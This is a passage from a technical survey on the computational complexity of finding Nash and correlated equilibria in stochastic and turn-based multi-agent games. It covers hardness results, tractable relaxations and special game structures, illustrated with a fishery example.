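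Jin and colleagues proved that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in endless turn-based games, even with a constant discount factor and with each agent earning rewards at no more than four states. Their games have as many agents as states. A turn-based game with a single state is trivial, and one with a known last step can be solved in polynomial time by working backwards. The agent in control at the last step takes its best action, the agent before it responds to that, and so on. An endless game has no last step to start from, and a stationary strategy must prescribe the same behavior at every visit to a state.

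Daskalakis and colleagues reduced the number of agents needed for the hardness result to two, with a discount factor of 1/2 and a constant approximation error. At that discount factor, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of an immediate one. Their proof holds despite the approximation and discounting, whereas the undecidability proofs do not, because they depend on exact play in rounds that agents almost never reach.

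### How a circuit becomes a two-agent game

Hansen and Nie later found a much simpler proof. It starts from a problem that Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, had shown to be PPAD-complete. The input is a circuit whose wires may form loops. Each node must receive the value 0, 1 or "undetermined", subject to three kinds of gate:

- A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- An OR gate outputs 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0.
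- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or 1 to both outputs, and if the input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

Without PURIFY gates, one could satisfy the whole circuit by leaving every node undetermined.

In the game, each node becomes a state where one agent chooses between action 0 and action 1. The node's value is 0 if the agent chooses action 1 with probability at most about 0.05, 1 if that probability is at least about 0.93, and undetermined otherwise.

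In the gadget for a NOT gate with input u and output v, agent 1 controls v and agent 2 controls u. If agent 1 chooses action 1 at v, it receives a fixed reward at the next step and nothing after that. If it chooses action 0, the game moves to u, where agent 1 earns 1 if agent 2 plays action 1 and 0 if agent 2 plays action 0. If agent 2 plays action 1 with probability p, then moving to u is worth between p/4 and p/4 + 1/12 to agent 1, where the 1/12 allows for any later rewards. Choosing action 1 at v is worth 0.165 if the fixed reward is 0.66.

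If u counts as 0, going there is worth at most about 0.096, so agent 1 takes the fixed reward and v becomes 1. If u counts as 1, going there is worth at least about 0.232, so agent 1 goes and v becomes 0. In each case, the wrong action lowers agent 1's payoff by almost 0.07. If no agent can gain more than 0.0006 by changing its strategy, agent 1 takes the wrong action less than 1% of the time, and the gate still works.

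The OR gate is similar, except that one action leads to either of the two inputs with equal probability. The PURIFY gate has two output states that compare the same input with different fixed rewards. One output is sure to be 0 whenever the input probability is below a midpoint, and the other is sure to be 1 whenever it is above, so at least one output is always determined.

Any approximate equilibrium of this game gives a solution to the circuit problem, so Hansen and Nie proved that finding one is PPAD-hard for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Earlier proofs had shown only that some such constant exists. The agents strictly alternate turns and never have more than two actions. They can alternate because the circuit problem stays hard when its nodes form two groups and every gate takes its inputs from one group and sends its outputs to the other.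 Daskalakis and colleagues had to use an intricate coloring to reorganise their circuits so that each agent's rewards in different parts of the game didn't conflict.

### Why correlation does not help

A coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute in a one-shot game. It is a list of probabilities, one for each joint action. An agent's payoffs from following the arrangement and from ignoring it are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. A Nash equilibrium also requires the agents to randomise independently. Each joint probability must then be a product of the agents' individual probabilities, which makes the problem nonlinear.

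This advantage disappears in a turn-based game with stationary strategies. The public coin in the fishery could link the agents' choices because both chose at the same moment. When only one agent chooses at each state, a joint distribution over actions is just that agent's own randomisation. A stationary arrangement also can't link a choice at one state to a later choice at another, because it makes a fresh draw at every visit. Stationary CCEs and stationary Nash equilibria therefore coincide in turn-based games, as Daskalakis and colleagues observe. Since turn-based games are a special case of stochastic games, finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard in general. But if strategies may also depend on the step number, polynomial-time algorithms can find a CCE.

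### How large an error the proofs allow

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that two versions of the problem are hard. In a *perfect* ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever the starting state. The weaker version only requires that no agent can gain more than ε on average over the starting states. This version is more relevant to learning, because we cannot expect agents to learn good behavior in states they rarely visit.

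Finding a perfect equilibrium is PPAD-hard at a constant error, with no further assumption. For the weaker version, hardness has been proved unconditionally only for errors of c/S, where S is the number of states and c is a constant. If the starting state is equally likely to be any of the S states, an average error of c/S means that the errors at all the states add up to at most c, so no single state has an error above c and every gate works. A constant average error does not guarantee this. In a game with 10,000 states, an average error of 0.001 allows a total error of 10, which is enough for 100 states to have errors of 0.1 each, and the gates at those states could all fail.

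Hardness at a constant average error therefore requires circuits that remain hard to solve even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may fail. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that such circuits exist. Their "PCP for PPAD" conjecture is named after the PCP theorem, a similar result about NP. Daskalakis and colleagues used the conjecture as an assumption in 2022.

Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that OpenAI has announced a proof of a stronger form of the conjecture in a preprint dated September 2026. The stronger form also limits how much the translation enlarges the problem. If the proof is correct, the last theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues holds without any unproved assumption. Panageas and colleagues still state one of their results conditionally, and *Fixed Sets and the Hardness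 of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) lists the conjecture as an assumption.

The main results for stationary equilibria in discounted games are as follows:

| What an algorithm must find | Kind of game | Error allowed | Difficulty | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Concurrent, any number of agents | Polynomially small | PPAD-complete | Jin and colleagues, with earlier one-shot results |
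| Perfect Nash equilibrium or CCE | Turn-based, 2 agents | Constant | PPAD-hard | Daskalakis and colleagues |
| Nash equilibrium or CCE, on average over starting states | Turn-based, 2 agents | c/S | PPAD-hard | Daskalakis and colleagues |
| The same | Turn-based, 2 agents | Constant | PPAD-hard if the PCP for PPAD conjecture holds | Daskalakis and colleagues |
| Nash equilibrium | Turn-based, 2 agents | None | PPAD-complete | Hansen and Nie, with Daskalakis and colleagues |
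| Nash equilibrium | Turn-based, 4 agents | None | At least as hard as comparing sums of square roots | Hansen and Nie |

### Exact equilibria with three or four agents

The last two rows of the table show how much the number of agents matters when no error is allowed. Hansen and Nie proved that a two-agent turn-based game described by fractions always has a stationary equilibrium consisting of fractions. Lemke's algorithm, a classic method that moves from corner to corner of a geometric figure, can therefore find one in principle. They leave open whether such a method would work well in practice.

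With three agents, it may be impossible to write an equilibrium's probabilities as exact fractions. In one of Hansen and Nie's games, the agents take turns choosing whether to pass or stop the game, and the payoffs give each a reason to be slightly unpredictable. In the only stationary equilibrium, each agent passes with probability about 0.9185, whose exact formula contains √2.

A fourth agent can turn such numbers into a comparison. This agent either takes a fixed reward or enters one of several three-agent games at random, and entering is better exactly when a sum of square roots, √a₁ + … + √aₙ, exceeds a given whole number t. Finding an exact equilibrium therefore determines which is larger. The two quantities can agree to many decimal places, and nobody has proved that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to separate them. The difficulty is in finding an exact equilibrium,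 so it matters little to a developer who can accept a small error.

### Is PPAD really hard?

All these theorems depend on the unproved belief that PPAD contains problems outside P. Proving it would also prove that P does not equal NP, because solutions to PPAD problems are easy to check and, if P equalled NP, would also be easy to find. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. OpenAI released its PPAD preprint in October as one of 722 manuscripts, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that none of them brought an answer to P versus NP closer.

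Cryptography provides further evidence that equilibria are hard to find. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive the hardness of PPAD from the security of cryptographic methods, including some based on lattices and on repeated squaring. A fast algorithm for Nash equilibria would break those methods. This is stronger evidence than a lack of progress on equilibria alone, because many people have tried to break the methods for other reasons.

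Even so, widely used hardness assumptions can fail. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic NP-complete problem, requires time exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that many other lower bounds depended on the hypothesis. The PPAD-hardness proofs above don't depend on it, and the new 3-SAT algorithm still takes far longer than polynomial time. But any precise estimate of the time needed to find an equilibrium that assumed the hypothesis must be rechecked.

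### From computers to markets

Computer scientists argue that a market can't reach an equilibrium that a laptop can't find, because the laptop could simulate the market with only a modest loss of speed. This challenges economists, who often assume that markets reach equilibrium, and developers, who may hope the same of a population of agents. By the same argument, unless PPAD problems are easy, no efficient learning rule can bring agents to an approximate stationary equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds in every two-agent discounted game. If the agents randomise, the simulation does too, so the argument also needs the assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD problems quickly.

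Learning agents face a harder task than a computer that is given the game's rewards and transitions, because they must discover these by playing. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that no efficient algorithm can learn stationary coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) in general, whereas a single agent can efficiently learn a nearly optimal stationary strategy. The argument applies to any efficient program, so making the agents more intelligent does not avoid the problem.

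The hardness proofs do not apply to agents that start at an equilibrium. A designer who builds an environment around a known equilibrium can simply give the agents their strategies, and each agent can quickly check that it has nothing to gain by changing its own. In the fishery, a regulator could announce that everyone should fish lightly. But if the rewards change or a new agent arrives, the old strategies may no longer be an equilibrium, and someone would then have to search for a new one.

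The theorems concern the worst case. Real markets may not encode circuits as Hansen and Nie's games do, and an algorithm that fails on those games might succeed on every game that anyone plays. Simple limits on size or complexity would not guarantee this, because the hard games already have only two agents, two actions per state and a short effective horizon. The cryptographic evidence also goes beyond the worst case, since it provides ways to generate hard problems at random. Simulations can help to answer the separate question of how difficult typical games are.

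Accepting an approximate equilibrium is a more promising way around these results. For payoffs between $0 and $1 million, Hansen and Nie's theorem applies only when no agent is allowed to gain more than about $600 by changing its strategy. They acknowledge that this threshold is small, and their proof does not cover a developer who would accept $10,000. Allowing larger errors does make some related problems easy. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) identifies fractions of failed gates above which certain circuit problems can be solved in polynomial time. For one-shot games between two agents, Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis found a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 1/3, and *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites a later algorithm with a smaller error. But an error of one third is too large for most purposes,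 because an agent could still gain as much as a third of the full payoff range by changing its strategy.

Structure in real games can make equilibria easier to find, but a small change to the game can remove that advantage. Panageas and colleagues show this for a market that assigns goods without real money, such as rooms to students. Each of N buyers receives one unit of artificial money and spends it on probabilities of getting each of N goods. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which every good is fully allocated. If each student rates every room as either good or bad, an algorithm by Vazirani and Yannakakis finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. If students may also use one intermediate rating, the problem becomes PPAD-complete for errors proportional to 1/N. If the PCP for PPAD conjecture holds, finding an approximate equilibrium is hard even for some constant error. A polynomial-time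 algorithm does exist for an error of 1/e, about 0.37 on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

Turn-based games have a similar boundary between easy and hard cases. Jin and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for games where each agent earns rewards at only one state, which it controls, and those rewards all have the same sign. Adding one more rating or a few more rewards can make the problem hard again, so a developer who relies on such structure has to show that the actual environment meets the theorem's exact conditions.

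## Algorithms that work when strategies, precision or the equilibrium concept are relaxed

The undecidability proof assumes exact play and memory with no fixed limit, and the PPAD-hardness proofs assume stationary strategies. Dropping one of these conditions often makes the problem solvable, but the question being answered is then somewhat different. A developer can limit the agents' memory, accept a small error, or change what counts as an equilibrium. Most of the algorithms below decide whether an acceptable equilibrium exists, but two only find some equilibrium, whatever its payoffs.

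### Limiting memory

An agent with a pure stationary strategy always takes the same action in the same state. A game has only finitely many combinations of such strategies, so an algorithm could try them all. Ummels and Wojtczak proved that the constrained existence problem is NP-complete when agents are restricted to these strategies. A list with one action per state is a short certificate for a "yes" answer.

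The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a turn-based game between two players. Player 0 declares each statement (X₁, not-X₁, X₂, not-X₂ and so on) true or false. A chance move then either picks one statement, paying player 1 if player 0 declared it true, or tests whether the declarations satisfy the formula. With two variables, the chance move picks each statement about X₁ with probability 1/4, picks each statement about X₂ with probability 1/8, and runs the test with probability 1/8. In the constrained problem, the equilibrium must be one in which player 0 surely wins and player 1 gets exactly 1/2. The test always has some chance of paying player 1, so the only way to reach 1/2 is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8. Player 0 must therefore declare exactly one statement of each pair true, and the declarations must satisfy the formula.

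If stationary strategies may randomise, the unknowns are probabilities instead of actions. Ummels and Wojtczak write the conditions for an equilibrium as polynomial equations and inequalities, which places the problem in PSPACE. Hansen and Sølvsten proved in 2020 that the problem is ∃R-complete, according to *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-Player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and colleagues, 2025). Hansen and Sølvsten's proof needs seven players.

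### A game whose best payoff is a square root

Ummels and Wojtczak show how irrational numbers enter with a four-player game that depends on a number p between 0 and 1. Players 1 and 2 take turns. The player on turn can quit for a payoff of 1/2, and player 0 then loses. If the player on turn stays, one of two things happens:

- With probability p, the game ends. Player 3 wins, and the player on turn gets 1/2 on average.
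- Otherwise, player 0 decides. With probability x it passes the turn to the other player, and with probability 1 − x it ends the game, in which case the player on turn wins and player 3 gets nothing.

The player who is not on turn gets nothing when the game ends. Player 0 wins as long as nobody quits, so it needs to make each turn worth at least 1/2:

(p/2 + (1 − p)(1 − x)) / (1 − (1 − p)²x²) ≥ 1/2.

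The denominator accounts for the possibility that the turn comes back. The inequality holds when x is at most 1/(1 + √p). Player 3 wants x to be as large as possible, because every pass gives it another chance to win. At the largest allowed x, its payoff is p / (1 − (1 − p)x), which equals √p.

For p = 1/4, player 0 passes with probability 2/3 and player 3 gets 1/2. For p = 1/2, player 0 must pass with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and player 3 gets 1/√2, or about 0.707. Both of these numbers are irrational. If player 0 rounds the probability up to 0.59, a turn is worth only 0.498, so players 1 and 2 quit. If player 0 rounds it down to 0.58, they stay, but player 3's payoff falls to 0.704.

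The difference is tiny in a single game, but Ummels and Wojtczak combine several copies with different values of p. Deciding whether player 3 can reach a given payoff then means comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. Hansen and Nie found the same comparison in exact equilibria with four agents.

### What agents lose without memory

Stationary strategies also rule out some good equilibria, because an agent without memory cannot tell whom to punish. In another of Ummels and Wojtczak's games, player 0 wins if players 1 and 2 both keep to a path on which they lose. Either of them can leave the path for a state where player 0 must choose which of the two wins. If player 0 remembers who left, it can let the other one win, so neither gains by leaving. A stationary strategy makes the same choice whoever left, so at least one of the two has a chance of winning by leaving. Player 0 therefore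 cannot win in any stationary equilibrium. Light fishing depends on memory in the same way in the version of the fishery with a depletion probability of 0.45.

Forbidding randomisation can also stop a player from winning. Ummels and Wojtczak describe a game in which player 0 has to toss a coin to decide which of two other players wins, because each stays in the game for the chance of winning. If player 0 used a pure strategy, one of them would be certain to lose and would leave, and player 0 would then lose as well.

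Researchers disagree about how serious the restriction to stationary strategies is. Asadi and colleagues consider it desirable in practice, because strategies with large memory need complex controllers that are harder to implement. Henzinger and Thejaswini reply that a robot without memory would absurdly have to repeat the same action every time it returned to a place. A designer can add memory to the description of the state, but this makes the game much larger.

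A "yes" is more useful to a developer than a "no". Memory gives an agent no advantage against stationary opponents, so a "yes" also holds for agents that can remember. If the answer is "no", agents with memory might still be able to sustain an acceptable outcome by punishing one another.

### Accepting a small error with stationary strategies

Asadi and colleagues keep the restriction to stationary strategies but allow an error of ε. Their algorithm must answer "yes" if an exact equilibrium meets the payoff requirements, and "no" if not even an ε-Nash equilibrium meets them to within ε. Either answer is acceptable in borderline cases where neither condition holds, which makes the problem easier.

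The algorithm guesses a set of strategies and then checks it. The main difficulty is writing down the guess, because some probabilities in an exact equilibrium may be extremely small. Asadi and colleagues show this with a five-player game built from a chain of n components. In the required equilibrium, each component forces one of the players to use the square of the previous component's probability. Starting from 1/2, the chain produces 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, down to 1/2^(2^n). With ten components, the last probability is below 10^−308. With thirty, it would take more than a billion digits to write in binary.

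Asadi and colleagues prove that the probabilities never need to be much smaller than this. They store the probabilities as floating-point numbers, which consist of a few leading digits and an exponent, so the thirty-component probability needs an exponent of only 31 bits. Rounding the leading digits changes each probability by a small percentage and the agents' payoffs only slightly, so an exact equilibrium becomes an approximate one with a short description.

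Checking the guess is harder than usual because the numbers are so extreme. For each agent, the algorithm has to query an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that solves any NP problem in one step, to determine whether the agent would gain too much by switching strategies. The resulting complexity class is FNP^NP, where the F means that the algorithm finds a solution instead of only answering yes or no. Asadi and colleagues also proved that the yes-or-no version is NP-hard, so allowing an error does not make the problem easy.

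The tiny probabilities may be necessary only for exact equilibria. In the five-player game, an approximate equilibrium can use probabilities of ordinary length. Asadi and colleagues conjecture that this holds for every game. If so, the yes-or-no problem would be in NP.

### Accepting a small error with unlimited memory

In July 2026, Henzinger and Thejaswini removed the restriction on memory. Their algorithm solves the same approximate problem for any game, concurrent or turn-based, that is certain to end whatever the agents do. If it answers "yes", some ε-Nash equilibrium meets the payoff requirements to within ε, and if it answers "no", no exact equilibrium meets them.

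**Truncate the strategies.** Suppose the game has N states in which play continues, and the smallest transition probability is p. From any state, some route of at most N steps leads to an ending, so play ends within N steps with probability at least p^N. The chance that play survives k blocks of N steps is therefore at most (1 − p^N)^k. Once this chance is small enough, what the agents plan to do afterwards hardly affects their payoffs, and stationary strategies can replace their plans. If rewards lie between −R and R, the number of blocks must satisfy

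(1 − p^N)^k ≤ ε/(8R).

With 10 states, a smallest probability of 1/2, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, the horizon is 4,486 blocks, or 44,860 steps. Reducing ε to 0.001 only raises it to about 92,000 steps, but doubling the number of states to 20 while keeping ε = 0.1 raises it to about 92 million.

These figures are for the case where play ends as slowly as possible. If a developer knows that play ends with probability at least 1/2 at every step, a horizon of seven steps is enough for the same argument.

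**Each plan can be summarised with two numbers per agent.** A plan that depends on thousands of past steps is far too long to store, but all that matters is each agent's payoff if it follows the plan and the most it could get by deviating alone. Henzinger and Thejaswini call the list of these numbers a characteristic vector. When both agents always fish lightly, each agent's pair is (0.50, 0.50) in the original fishery and (0.50, 0.53) in the version with slower depletion. A plan is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent's second number exceeds its first by more than ε.

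The algorithm starts with the vectors of all stationary plans and works backwards. At each step, it combines the agents' possible action probabilities with the vectors available at the next states. Because there are infinitely many vectors, it divides the space into small cubes and keeps every cube that contains at least one possible vector. Finally, it checks whether any remaining cube for the starting state contains an acceptable vector.

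Each backward step can add a rounding error as large as the side of a cube, so the cubes must be tiny to keep the total error small over 44,860 steps. With two agents, each vector has four numbers, and the example above needs roughly 10^25 cubes per state. Each additional agent adds two more numbers to the vector. The problem is solvable in principle with this algorithm, but nobody could run it as it stands on this ten-state game.

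Henzinger and Thejaswini also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, even in turn-based games. Their proof encodes formulas such as "there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ that makes all these clauses true". A player called Eve chooses x₁ and x₃, and a coin toss determines x₂. The game then picks a clause at random, and Eve must name a part of it that is true. Each possible statement has its own player, who had an earlier chance to end the game. If Eve makes a false claim, one of these players would have done better by ending the game then.

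The hardness proof requires a very small ε, about one in 157 million for a formula with 20 variables and 50 clauses, so it does not show that the problem is hard at a tolerance of 1%. A gap also remains between the PSPACE lower bound and the exponential-time algorithm. For concurrent games that may never end, it is still unknown whether any algorithm can solve the approximate problem.

### Equilibria in which everyone surely wins or surely loses

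Exact equilibria are easier to handle when the required outcome specifies that each player wins with probability 0 or 1. Ummels and Wojtczak study this case in turn-based games where each player either wins or loses. An algorithm can decide whether such an equilibrium exists, even when strategies may use unlimited memory.

The algorithm first finds the states from which a designated loser could secure some chance of winning even if all the other players united against it. No equilibrium with the required outcome can reach these states, because the loser would have a reason to deviate. The algorithm deletes them, treats the remaining game as if a single controller made every decision, and checks whether that controller can produce the required outcome with probability 1. If it can, the players form an equilibrium by following the controller's plan and uniting against anyone who departs from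 it.

The check takes polynomial time for common objectives such as ending in a goal state or returning to a charging station infinitely often. More complicated objectives can make it NP-complete or PSPACE-complete. Pure strategies with finite memory are always enough.

This method does not apply to the ten-player game in the undecidability proof, because the requirement there fixes only player 0's outcome. A developer can therefore use the method only if the specification fixes every agent's outcome, as in a protocol where every component must complete its task. It would not work for a market where each trader has some chance of a profit.

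### Agents that consider only the best or worst case

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent maximises its expected payoff given the others' strategies. A lottery that loses $100 with probability 0.99 and wins $10,000 with probability 0.01 has an expected payoff of $1, so an agent that maximises expected payoff accepts it, though many people would not. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, in *Finding Equilibria* (2025), study agents with extreme attitudes to risk. A pessimist values a gamble at its lowest possible payoff, here −$100, and an optimist values it at its highest, here $10,000. In an extreme risk-sensitive equilibrium, no agent can improve its own valuation by changing its strategy alone.

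Brice and colleagues proved that the constrained existence problem for these equilibria is NP-complete in turn-based games with payoffs at the end and no limit on memory. If all the agents are optimists, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Henzinger and Thejaswini later extended the NP-completeness result to concurrent games that are certain to end.

The problem becomes easier because the valuations depend on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. A player can no longer store a counter in an exact probability, as player 0 did in the undecidability proof. Players still need some memory, but Brice and colleagues show that 3np − 2n + p + 1 memory states are enough for a game with n states and p players. For example, a game with ten states and three players needs at most 74 memory states.

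One of their examples shows why memory and randomness are needed. Two pessimists take turns deciding whether to leave a loop. The one that leaves gets 1 and the other gets 2, but both get 0 if they stay forever. For an equilibrium in which each values the game at 1, each must leave in some possible run of play. If one of them decides by tossing a private coin, it can ignore the result and hold out for 2 without the other knowing that it cheated. If the game instead begins with a visible coin toss, the agents can agree in advance who leaves on heads and who on tails. Each can then see when the other breaks the agreement, and respond by refusing to leave too.

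Brice and colleagues suggest that pessimism suits safety-critical systems that cannot tolerate any chance of a bad outcome, and that optimism suits hackers who can retry an attack many times. Most trained agents, however, maximise expected reward, so an extreme risk-sensitive equilibrium does not guarantee stability among them. An agent may gain on average by taking a risk that a pessimist would refuse. Henzinger and Thejaswini call the concept a strong idealisation. They suggest studying agents that ignore bad outcomes only when their probability falls below some threshold, but nobody has shown that the problem is decidable for such agents.

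A more moderate attitude to risk does not help in general. Economists often use the entropic risk measure, which values a random payoff X at

−(1/ρ) · ln E[e^(−ρX)].

A positive ρ gives more weight to bad outcomes and a negative ρ to good ones. The measure approaches the pessimist's valuation as ρ tends to infinity, the optimist's as ρ tends to minus infinity, and the ordinary expected payoff as ρ tends to zero. The general problem is undecidable because it includes the undecidable case of ordinary expected payoffs.

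### Correlated play with a clock

Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is PPAD-hard, but backward induction avoids this difficulty if the agents' strategies may also depend on the step number. The algorithm picks a last step far enough away that later rewards hardly matter, and solves the payoff table at each state for that step. It then works back one step at a time, adding the discounted value of what follows to each entry and solving the new tables. Each table needs one linear program, so the total time is polynomial in the size of the game for a fixed discount factor.

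The result is an approximate CCE of the whole game. At the last step, no agent gains by ignoring the plan. If this holds from some step onwards, it also holds one step earlier, because the table already includes the value of following the plan later. The only error comes from rewards after the last step.

In the fishery, the discount factor is 0.8, and everything after 21 steps is worth less than 0.01. With one step left, both agents fish heavily, since there is no future to protect. The choice changes as soon as there are two steps left:

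| Steps left | Value to an agent if both fish lightly | Value if it alone fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

When two or more steps remain, light fishing by both agents is an equilibrium of the table, and so is heavy fishing by both. The linear program can select the one with the higher total payoff, so the plan is to fish lightly for 20 steps and heavily on the last. Each agent gets about 0.497, close to the 0.50 each would get if both always fished lightly.

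Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in each state does not always produce the best overall plan, because the threat of a poor outcome in one state can deter agents from entering it. Backward induction therefore finds an equilibrium but does not determine whether one with given payoffs exists.

In a turn-based game, only one player moves at a time, so there are no simultaneous moves to correlate and the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. With a discount factor of 1/2 and payoffs between 0 and 1, looking 11 steps ahead brings the error below 0.0005. Finding a stationary equilibrium with an error of 0.0005 is PPAD-hard.

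The clock matters because the guarantee applies from the start of the plan and provides little assurance for agents near its end. Having the agents always look 11 steps ahead, so that they never reach the last step, cannot always produce an equilibrium unless PPAD problems are easy. Each agent would then act the same way whenever it returned to a state, which is a stationary strategy, and the hardness results apply to such strategies. The method also needs the clock to be common to all agents. In concurrent games, it needs a shared source of randomness and tables that grow exponentially with the number of agents.

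### Agents that are cautious and imprecise

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi instead start from how people behave. In their *risk-averse quantal response equilibria*, agents are cautious about one another and choose imprecisely, unlike agents in ordinary game theory. Each agent evaluates its actions as if the others' strategies might shift somewhat against it, and it takes better actions more often without always taking the best one.

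In one common model of imprecision, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), where T measures how random the agent is. If light fishing is worth 0.50, heavy fishing is worth 0.40 and T is 0.1, the agent fishes lightly about 73% of the time. Its average payoff is about 0.027 lower than if it always fished lightly.

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi proved that such equilibria can be computed efficiently in every payoff table and every stochastic game with a fixed last step, if the agents are cautious and random enough. The required levels of caution and randomness do not depend on the game's payoffs. Roughly speaking, each agent plays against an imagined opponent with exactly opposed interests, and games of that kind are easy to solve. The real agents affect one another only through the limits on what the imagined opponent can do.

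This is consistent with the undecidability result for moderate attitudes to risk, which concerns whether an equilibrium with given payoffs exists. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi compute an equilibrium without requiring particular payoffs, and only over a fixed number of steps. Their equilibrium concept fits human play in several two-player experiments, but a developer would have to build the same caution and randomness into artificial agents. An agent that later learned to choose more precisely could gain by leaving the equilibrium.

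### The price of each relaxation

| Relaxation | What the algorithm does | Complexity | What is given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure stationary strategies | Decides whether an acceptable equilibrium exists | NP-complete | Punishment and randomisation |
| Stationary strategies | The same | ∃R-complete | Punishment that depends on the past |
| Stationary strategies, error ε | Finds an acceptable ε-equilibrium if an acceptable exact one exists | In FNP^NP; yes-or-no version NP-hard | Punishment and exactness |
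| Any strategies, error ε | Decides whether an acceptable equilibrium exists, except in borderline cases | Exponential time; PSPACE-hard | Exactness, and games that may never end |
| Every player surely wins or surely loses | Decides whether the required equilibrium exists | Polynomial time for common objectives | Outcomes with intermediate chances |
| Extreme pessimists and optimists | Decides whether an acceptable equilibrium exists | NP-complete; polynomial time if all are optimists | Concern for how likely an outcome is |
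| CCE with a clock | Finds some approximate CCE | Polynomial time for a fixed discount factor | Independent choices, stationary play and control over payoffs |
| Risk-averse quantal response | Finds some equilibrium | Tractable with a fixed last step and enough caution and randomness | Best responses and control over payoffs |

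## Algorithms that work when the game has special structure

A developer can restrict the kind of game instead of relaxing what counts as an equilibrium. If the agents' interests are exactly opposed, or if a single quantity tracks all the agents' interests, a stationary equilibrium can be easy to find, and simple learning rules can reach it. These guarantees hold only if the real environment has the assumed structure. This is hard to check when the agents come from several developers, because developers seldom know what others train their agents to maximise.

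### Two agents with opposed interests

Shapley's proof that every two-player zero-sum discounted game has a value is also an algorithm. It starts from a guess V(s) of what each state is worth to agent 1. For each state s, it then writes a payoff table with the entries

(1 − γ) r(s, **a**) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, **a**) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Linear programming finds the value of this table, which becomes the new guess for s.

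If two sets of guesses differ by at most d at every state, the entries of their tables differ by at most γd, and so do the values of the tables. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most γ, which makes it a contraction. With rewards between −1 and 1 and an initial guess of 0 everywhere, the error falls below 0.01 within 21 rounds when γ is 0.8 and within 459 rounds when γ is 0.99.

The method works because a zero-sum payoff table has only one value. When agents have separate goals, one table can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the update has no single result. Jin and colleagues cite a proof by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman that this kind of iteration can fail to converge in such games.

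Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the same payoffs, so computing the game's value also determines whether an acceptable equilibrium exists. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich that independent policy gradient converges in two-player zero-sum games. Under this learning rule, each agent repeatedly adjusts its strategy in the direction that most increases its own payoff.

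Exact solutions are less well understood. According to Hansen and Nie, the precise complexity of computing exact optimal strategies in concurrent zero-sum games was still open in October 2025, though the problem is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots. In turn-based games, pure strategies are enough, and an exact solution takes polynomial time for any fixed discount factor. Jin and colleagues describe the problem as open when the discount factor approaches 1. A discount factor of 0.999999999 takes only nine digits to write down, but Shapley's method would need about 4.6 billion rounds to bring the error below 0.01.

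Board games and two-player poker are zero-sum, but few commercial interactions are. For example, when two companies' agents bargain over a price, both lose if they fail to agree. Adding a fictitious third agent that absorbs the difference always makes the payoffs sum to zero, but Shapley's argument does not cover games with three agents.

### Games with a potential

A Markov potential game is a stochastic game with a function Φ, the potential, that tracks every agent's incentives at once. If any agent i changes its strategy from π_i to π_i′ while the others keep theirs, then from every state s

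V_i(s; π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(s; π_i, π_−i) = Φ(s; π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(s; π_i, π_−i),

where π_−i stands for the strategies of the other agents. A set of strategies that maximises Φ is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could gain by changing its strategy would also raise Φ. Leonardos and colleagues proved that at least one equilibrium is pure.

The potential also explains why independent learning works. Each agent's payoff has the same slope as Φ in that agent's own strategy, so when all the agents take gradient steps at the same time, each using only its own rewards, together they take one gradient step on Φ. With small enough steps, Φ never falls. Since Φ is bounded above, the steps must eventually become tiny, and Leonardos and colleagues show that the agents are then close to a Nash equilibrium.

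**A worked example.** Suppose that the two agents in the fishery belong to one company and each receives half of the total catch. Let p and q be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 fish heavily when the stock is Full. Each agent's value, starting from Full, is

Φ(p, q) = (2 + p + q) / (4 + 6p + 6q − 4pq).

Because the agents have the same payoff, this value is also the potential. Its slope in p is

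4(q² + 2q − 2) / (4 + 6p + 6q − 4pq)²,

and the slope in q is the same with p and q exchanged. The slope in p is negative when q is below √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and positive when q is above it. Each agent therefore fishes more lightly if the other fishes heavily less than 73% of the time, and more heavily otherwise. At each step, both agents add ten times their slope to their current probability and stop at 0 or 1 if they would overshoot:

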